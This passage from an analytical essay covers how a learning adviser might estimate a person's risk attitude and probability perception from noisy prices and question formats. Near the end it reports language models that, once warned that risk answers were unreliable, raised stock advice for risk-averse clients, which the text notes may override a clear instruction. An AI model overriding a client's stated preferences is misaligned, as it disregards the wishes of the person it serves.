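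The pull should be stronger when the measurement is less reliable. Bakshi and colleagues calculate its size for the risk question in their study. The question's reliability was 0.47, where 1 would mean no noise, and other facts about the household predicted 21% of the variation in answers. When an answer moves by one level, the estimate of the person's attitude should move by (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or about a third of a level. This assumes that all of the change in people's answers was noise. A learner could shrink a fitted exponent in the same way, but if someone's attitude really is unusual, it would underestimate how unusual.

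The learner should collect reports of perceived probability in the same session as the prices, because recent experience can shift perception, as it did for the people Tong and colleagues tested. Even a recent report would not reveal whether someone failed to combine the probability with the prize, but the learner can check for this with riskless mirrors. A fuller model would also include curved utility and an elevation parameter for both perception and the risk function.

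### Which question comes next?

The learner can begin with cheap questions and stop when no plausible answer would change its advice. The times below are rough guesses.

| Question or task | Time | What the answer would change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an earlier price again | Seconds | The estimate of response noise |
| Ask whether a changed price was a slip or a change of mind | Seconds | Which of the two prices to use |
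| Ask how many of 20 such tickets would win | Seconds | Perception, a, in that format |
| Price the same gamble shown as a picture | A minute | The ratio of perception in the two formats |
| Estimate the shares shown in several pictures | A few minutes | Perception of pictures, and so b |
| Price mirrors that the person knows are riskless | A few minutes | The estimate of errors in combining chances and prizes |
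| Compare two steps on the person's own curve | Several minutes | The risk function's exponent, b |
| Turn over a full deck of 100 cards, then price the ticket | Ten minutes or more | Perception, by bringing it closer to accurate |
| Repeat the comparison with new prizes | Weeks | Confidence that b is stable |

If the endorsed price lies between $5 and $13, the adviser should buy a $4 ticket and decline a $14 one. It doesn't need to ask anything first, because no answer would change either decision.

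Asking a client about a changed answer can work much better than discounting the answer. Bakshi and colleagues gave the language models 200 scripted conversations in which a client's risk answer had changed by one level. The change shifted the recommended share of stocks by 33.5 points on average. Warning the models that such answers are unreliable reduced the shift to 17.8 points, but it also made them about half as responsive to clients who had really changed their minds. Asking one clarifying question reduced the shift to 1.9 points when the client said the new answer was a mistake, and the models still responded fully when the client confirmed the change. Real clients would reply less clearly than the scripted ones.

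### One observation and two answers

Suppose the person's prices have an exponent of 0.65 when chances are shown as percentages and 0.85 when they are shown as pictures. If the 0.65 is treated as exact and the 0.85 has a standard error of 0.10, the price of the 5% ticket falls from $13.00 to about $7.90. One standard error either way gives a range from about $5.90 to $10.30.

The learner gives equal odds to the three accounts of this curve from earlier: all attitude, equal parts attitude and misperception, and all misperception.

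If people read pictures perfectly, only the risk function bends their prices, so the three accounts predict exponents of 0.65, 0.806 and 1 for pictures. The likelihood of the observed 0.85 is proportional to

exp(−½·((0.85 − predicted exponent)/0.10)²),

which is 0.135 for all attitude, 0.909 for equal parts and 0.325 for all misperception. Dividing each by their total of 1.369 gives probabilities of about 10%, 66% and 24%.

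Pictures might remove only half the distortion, in the sense that the perception exponent becomes its square root. If the distortion is all misperception, the perception exponent rises from 0.65 to 0.806, and because the risk function is straight, the predicted overall exponent is also 0.806. If misperception and risk attitude contribute equally, the perception exponent rises from 0.806 to 0.898, and multiplying it by the risk function's exponent of 0.806 gives an overall exponent of 0.724.

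| Account | Endorsed price of the 5% ticket | Probability if people read pictures perfectly | Probability if pictures remove half the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attitude | $13.0 | 10% | 9% |
| Equal parts | $8.9 | 66% | 30% |
| All misperception | $5.0 | 24% | 61% |
| Average endorsed price | | $8.4 | $6.9 |

Given the same prices, an adviser offered the ticket for $7.50 should buy it if people read pictures perfectly and decline it if pictures remove only half the distortion. The prices can't show which assumption is true because they are almost equally likely under both, with odds of only about 1.1 to 1 in favour of the second.

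More prices could widen the disagreement. Suppose that after hundreds of answers, the exponent for pictures settled at 0.806 with almost no error. A learner that trusted the pictures completely would become sure of the equal-parts explanation and an endorsed price of $8.90. A learner that thought the pictures removed half the distortion would become just as sure of the all-misperception explanation and a price of $5.00. The gap between their prices would grow from about $1.50 to $3.90.

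A direct test of how people read pictures is more useful. Suppose the learner thinks both assumptions about pictures are equally likely before it sees any prices. Once it has seen them, the average endorsed price is about $7.6. The learner then asks the person to estimate the shares in a series of pictures and fits an exponent to the estimates, with a standard error of 0.05. The average endorsed price rises to about $8.8 if the exponent is 0.95 and falls to about $5.3 if it is 0.80. This test works only if people perceive the pictures the same way when they price gambles as when they estimate shares.

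### Acting before the doubt is gone

With both assumptions about pictures still equally likely and no perception test, there is about a 9% chance that the curve is all attitude, a 47% chance that it is equal parts attitude and misperception, and a 43% chance that it is all misperception. Suppose an adviser is offered the ticket for $7.50. Buying wastes $2.50 if the curve is all misperception, for an expected cost of about $1.08. Declining forgoes $5.50 if the curve is all attitude and about $1.40 if it is equal parts, for an expected cost of about $1.17. Buying is slightly better, but the adviser can have little confidence in that choice.

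The $1.08 is also the most that further questions could be worth for this one ticket, because perfect knowledge would save that much on average. Ten minutes of turning over cards is probably too much trouble for that. If the stakes were a thousand times as large and the person's curve and utility stayed the same, the same doubt would cost about $1,080, so even an hour of questions would be reasonable.

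The three accounts nearly agree when many tickets pay out together, since a hundred tickets are worth only about $5.10 each even under the full inverse-S. An adviser should therefore decline to buy a hundred at $7.50 each under any of them, unless the person prefers to judge every ticket separately.

These calculations treat a dollar lost by wrongly correcting someone as equal to a dollar lost by failing to correct a mistake. An adviser might give more weight to the first loss, because it comes from overriding what the person said the ticket was worth to them. When Bakshi and colleagues warned the language models that risk answers were unreliable, the average advice for clients unwilling to take any financial risk rose from 4% stocks to 22%. That change could be a correction if the client ticked the wrong box, but if the client meant the answer, the adviser has ignored a clear instruction.

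The adviser can avoid some of this by showing both versions. It could say that the ticket wins once in 20 tries and pays $5 on average, that the person's earlier prices suggest it is worth about $13 to them, and that it costs $7.50. The person can then follow the earlier prices, follow the average or name another figure. This is closer to the interviews that the 2001 paper describes as preferable to its own correction.

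But people's answers may depend on how the adviser presents the choice. Suppose 30% of people accept whichever version comes first, while the rest are evenly split between the average and their earlier prices. If the average always comes first, 65% will choose it. A learner that counted this as endorsement would conclude that most people want the correction, and would correct the next person more readily. If it varied the order, it would see 65% choose the average when it came first and 35% when it came second. The 30-point difference would be the share of people who were following the order.

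A display can also distort the odds in a new direction. A picture with 95 blank squares might make winning seem less likely than it is. If perception had an exponent of 1.3 for pictures, prices with an exponent of 0.85 would imply a risk function with an exponent of about 0.65. The person would then have read the percentages correctly and would endorse the full $13, and the lower price for the picture would be the mistake.

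A language-model adviser may add its own bias. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that the models have default attitudes to risk, which are inconsistent and often change between prompts. If the adviser words its explanations freely, these defaults could affect how attractive each version sounds. Fixed wording would at least make the influence the same for everyone, and the learner could measure it by testing several wordings on different people.

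The learner should also keep the prices a person gave before receiving any advice, along with the format of every question. If a later test shows that its pictures misled people, the learner can redo the calculation without counting answers produced by those pictures as independent evidence.
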